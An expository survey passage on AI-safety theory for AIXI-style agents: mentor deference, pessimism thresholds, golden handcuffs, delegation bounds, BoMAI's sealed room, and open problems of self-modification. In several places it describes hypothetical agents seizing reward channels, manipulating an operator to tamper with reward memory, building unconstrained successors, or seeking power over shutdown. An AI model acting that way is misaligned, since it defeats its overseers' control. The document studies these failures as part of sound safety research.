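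A Bayes-optimal agent can escape because it may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and the rest to later starting points. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth $0.25+0.75\times0.45=0.5875$, which is more than 0.5, so the agent tries it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is only 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

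### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Like Inq, it explores more when it expects to learn more, in this case about the mentor's policy as well as the environment. Under assumptions like Inq's, and if Mentee's hypothesis class also contains the mentor's policy, the probability that Mentee asks the mentor goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

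In an experiment, an approximation of Mentee navigated a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of being a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7 percent of steps and earned more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. But only its exploration is safe, and a wrong belief can still lead Mentee into a trap when it acts on its own.

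Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend the protection to the agent's own choices. Their agent selects world-models in descending order of current weight until their total weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case performance across those models is best.

Suppose a robot can take a familiar corridor, worth 0.6 in every model, or a new shortcut. Model A has weight 0.90 and gives the shortcut a value of 0.9. Model B has weight 0.07 and gives it 0.5. Model C has weight 0.03 and predicts that the shortcut ends all reward. An ordinary Bayesian agent would value the shortcut at 0.845 and take it. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on $\beta$:

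| Threshold $\beta$ | Models considered | Worst case for the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | A | 0.9 | Shortcut |
| 0.95 | A and B | 0.5 | Corridor |
| 0.98 | A, B and C | 0 | Corridor |

If the corridor is closed and only the shortcut remains, the agent with $\beta=0.98$ has a worst-case value of 0 and always asks the mentor.

The agent also defers to the mentor at random. At each step it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring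 goes to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For an event $E$ that is easy enough to detect from the history, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$ is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true environment $\mu$. The proof uses a second environment $\mu_E$, which behaves like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The constant $c_E$ is the weight of $\mu_E$ divided by the weight of $\mu$. This ratio stays the same until $E$ happens, because the two environments make the same predictions until then. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the models that the agent considers, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The remaining risk is that the weight of $\mu$ temporarily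 falls so low that the agent stops considering $\mu_E$.

The threshold $\beta$ may have to be very close to 1. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.001$, keeping the risk below one percent requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action could help by raising the weight of $\mu$ before the agent takes over. If this weight reached 0.5, a threshold of 0.999995 would be enough.

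The designers do not need to describe $E$, or even think of it, but they must trust the mentor not to cause it. The theorem also assumes that the agent's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that true rewards never fall below some positive number.

A pessimistic agent can still behave differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so an observer testing for a slight bias eventually becomes 99 percent sure of one, which would rarely happen with the mentor alone. The safety theorem then implies that, if the agent is very pessimistic, the mentor usually makes the final choice that convinces the observer. The theorem limits only who takes the last step towards an event, so an agent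 could create a situation in which a normally harmless action by the mentor triggers a disaster.

Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism could discourage wireheading. An agent may be unsure whether its reward is the number typed at a keyboard or the satisfaction of the person typing it. A Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which. A pessimistic agent that considers both models evaluates this plan using the second, and so expects little reward from it. They stress that this argument is informal.

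### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect with a simpler design. The agent maximizes expected reward under an ordinary universal mixture, but it considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has come to expect high rewards, a novel plan offers little gain and risks a large loss. A mentor takes over whenever the best value the agent expects is $-1$ or less. If the agent gives probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its value is at most $1-(L+1)q$. With $L=1{,}999$, $q=0.001$ is therefore enough for the mentor to take over.

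The universal mixture always contains hypotheses in which everything continues as before until $E$ first happens and the reward is $-L$ from then on. Their weight depends on the length $K(E)$ of the shortest program that can recognize $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the optimizing part of the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Unlike the 2020 bound, this one holds with certainty and does not depend on the weight of the true environment.

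More protection requires more help. Every 10 extra bits in the description of $E$ make the required $L$ 1,024 times as large. The expected number of steps at which the agent defers for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

which is about 46,000 for $L=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $w(\mu)=0.01$. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. With the same discount factor and the schedule in the paper, these random turns take up about 19 percent of steps around step one million, and about 0.5 percent around step one trillion. In return, the agent does about as well as the best mentor from all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, however, so it may never reach a level of performance that no mentor can reach.

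### Delegation with a regret bound

These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor starting from the agent's current state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so falling into a trap counts as a loss. Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor must be "$\varepsilon$-sane", meaning that in every state it avoids actions that destroy long-run value and takes a long-run optimal action with probability above $\varepsilon$.

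Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and what the advisor would do in it. The agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, but takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. In the earlier example with two doors, a sane advisor would go left in one environment and right in the other. Neither door is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates, and the advisor picks the safe door.

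With suitable settings, Kosoy's bound on regret (on a scale from 0 to 1) shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the typical number of delegations grows at most in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the horizon 10,000 times as long, reduces the regret bound by a factor of 10 and allows about 10 times as many delegations. The advisor need not be skilled. In an environment without traps, an advisor that acts at random can be sane, and the agent still learns to act nearly optimally.

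The theorem covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the agent must observe the state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that without such restrictions, an algorithm will in general either keep asking for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They also show that an algorithm can avoid both when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

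Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many states by assuming that what is safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar ones. Their agent asks for help when no sufficiently similar state supports the action it is considering. Its average regret relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero. But for $n$-dimensional states, the bound on requests over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests when $n=1$ and about 530,000 when $n=10$.

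### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, limit what the agent can gain from power instead of limiting novelty. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who also enters its rewards. It works in episodes and maximizes only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to 0. The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when that episode's rewards are already fixed.

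This reasoning fails if the agent has the wrong model of its reward. It might believe its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually contains, and try to persuade the operator to start a process outside the room that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits the evidence as well as the true one.

BoMAI penalizes models for the memory they use to simulate an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ memory cells has a prior weight proportional to $b^\ell$, for some $b$ between 0 and 1. With $b=0.5$, needing 10 more cells divides a model's weight by 1,024. Simulating only the room should take less memory than simulating the outside world too, since a model of only the room can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends.

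BoMAI's safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model in which the agent could profit from outside events uses more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, as $b$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually uses only models that give it no reason to influence the outside world. A human mentor handles exploration, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

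The memory assumption is plausible but unproved. Cohen and colleagues offer only indirect evidence for it, which is that among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory. The guarantee also does not limit how long the agent may take to become unambitious. Because a human assigns the reward, BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

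### What happens to the proofs under self-reference

All these agents plan their own later actions, so the proofs don't require a model of the agent's own policy. The proofs do require the agent's class to contain the true environment and, in most cases, the mentor's policy. The papers do not consider worlds that contain copies of the agent, or mentors who predict it. As with AIXI, such a world or mentor may be too complex for the class. Kosoy's agent has a further problem because her hypotheses have fixed transition probabilities, and a copy that learns would make the environment change over time.

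A reflective oracle might solve part of this problem. Cohen and Hutter note that their safety proof works for any class of environments where adding the rule "if $E$ happens, reward is 0 forever" to one member gives another member. The class of environments that programs can generate with an oracle seems to have this property for events that the oracle can help detect. A full proof would also have to show that the oracle can compute the pessimistic agent's choices.

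Planning can also give an agent false beliefs about itself. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent optimizes as if it would never yield to a mentor. They compare it to an agent that believes its shutdown button does nothing, which might learn that people treat it differently after the button is pressed and try to gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own design to be more robust because the agent's internal value estimate triggers the handover to the mentor, but they do not prove this.

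The only direct published answer to corrupted actions is to assume them away, as the proof for BoMAI does by requiring that nobody has tampered with the computer. The other proofs appear to need a similar assumption. The pessimistic agent's theorem covers only actions that the agent selects, so it offers no protection if radiation turns "wait" into "press the button". If such a fault causes $E$ and the agent keeps receiving reward, this refutes the hypothesis that $E$ ends all reward, and the agent may then cause $E$ deliberately. Kosoy assumes that an action has the same effect whether the agent or the advisor takes it. If faults affect only the agent's actions, a choice that is safe for the advisor may not be safe for the agent.

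Ebtekar and Cohen say self-modification is an unsolved problem. Their agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might not be able to stop the successor. Their theorem suggests a partial defense. If a short program can recognize the creation of a successor from the history, and no mentor ever creates one, a large enough $L$ prevents the agent from doing so first. But the history may show only ordinary text sent to another computer, and no program can determine in general what code will do. The condition on mentors could also fail if they routinely install updates, because that would set a precedent for creating successors.

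BoMAI gains nothing within an episode from a successor outside the room. But because it is myopic, it also has no reason to preserve its own program after the episode ends, unlike an agent with long-term goals, which has a reason to preserve them. If BoMAI could edit its own code, the proof would not rule out its becoming a long-term planner. The assumption that nobody tampers with the computer excludes this case.

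### From conservative agents to trained systems

AIXI Labs, a safety research organization that announced its plans in 2026, intends to develop conservative variants of AIXI, inspired by Michael Cohen's work, and to build practical versions for agents based on large language models. Its founders think the practical versions will succeed only if there is enough time and alignment turns out to be easy. The organization also aims to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could threaten human survival, partly by looking for flaws in safety proposals, including its own.

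The plan depends on the belief that long-horizon agents that keep learning from reward approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. AIXI Labs says this claim needs a more rigorous argument. Its open questions include how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve, and how computational limits affect the preference for simple hypotheses.

A commenter on the announcement objects that this belief combines two claims. The commenter agrees that one can define a sequence of ideal agents that approaches AIXI, but sees little reason to think that systems trained by today's methods do the same. AIXI maximizes reward, whereas developers use reward to signal the behavior they want. Developers now mostly combine pretraining on existing data with reward over short episodes, because people can judge these fairly easily. The commenter expects developers to adopt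 longer horizons only if they can still convey what they want, and would prefer a theory of agents that try to work out what people want from them.

This objection does not refute the theorems, but it weakens the case for applying them to trained systems. It matters most for results about agents that maximize reward over a long future, such as the golden handcuffs. BoMAI's short episodes look more like current training, but its proof concerns an agent that explicitly maximizes reward within each episode. Training on short episodes does not guarantee that a system will have that goal. In reply to a different comment, a member of the lab describes large language models as the best known approximation of AIXI. If that is right, the theory is relevant to their predictions, but the safety theorems also depend on how an agent chooses its actions and when it hands over control.
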